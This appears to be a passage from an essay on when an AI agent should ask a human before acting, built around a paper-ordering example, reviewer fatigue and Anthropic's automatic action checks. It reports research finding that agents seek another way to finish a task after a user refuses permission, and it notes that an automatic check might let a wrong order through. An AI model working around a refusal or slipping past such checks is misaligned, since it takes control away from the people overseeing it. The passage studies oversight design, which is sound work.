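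The earlier rule assumed that the manager catches every wrong order. If she catches only a share r of them, asking is worthwhile when

r × p × L > c.

At r = 13.6%, the threshold rises from 5% to 37%. The coding figure probably doesn't apply to a single monthly question about paper, which is very different from 50 requests in one session. But the manager might have thirty routines that all require confirmation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each question wears the reviewer down, so beyond some point more oversight makes a system less safe. Eleven needless questions about a $24 box could lead her to approve the twelfth without noticing the price.

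The wording of the question also matters, because a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. It would be better to ask the manager, "Norden costs $58, up from $24 when you recorded this task. The store brand costs $22. Buy Norden, buy the store brand, or order nothing?" Eager's preview highlighted the item it had chosen, but this message also gives her a reason to reconsider.

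The agent's question should include "order nothing" as a separate answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that agents look for another way to finish the task after a user refuses permission. If the manager rejects Norden because the office no longer prints, an agent told only "no" may order the store brand instead.

The software could test whether the manager still reads its questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. For example, the agent might ask the manager to approve fifty boxes but not order them, whatever she answered. If she agreed, her other approvals would be very weak evidence that she had read those questions.

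### Steps that can be undone

The agent can search, open a product page and add paper to the cart without committing the manager to anything. Mistakes at these steps are very easy to undo, so L is close to zero and a question would waste her time. Placing the order does commit her, so the agent can save its one question for that step.

A single question about the whole order may also get more of her attention. Anthropic's coding users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, but they reject 39% of plans that the agent submits before starting work. (Plans give people more to disagree with, so attention may not explain the whole difference.)

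Anthropic's automatic check focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It also checks whether an action fits the user's request. A check like this might well still let the $58 order through, because the order follows the skill's instruction to buy one box of Norden.

How easily the manager can undo an order depends partly on the supplier. If she can cancel for free within a day, a wrong order that she notices in time might cost her $4 instead of $40. With a 50% chance of noticing, a wrong order costs her $22 on average, and the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 9%. If she were certain to notice, the threshold would be 50%. So the agent could sometimes order first and immediately send her a message with the price, the reason for any doubt and the deadline for canceling.

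This works less well after the office stops printing. The message would list the usual paper at the usual price, and the manager, who has received such a message every month, may not open it before the deadline.
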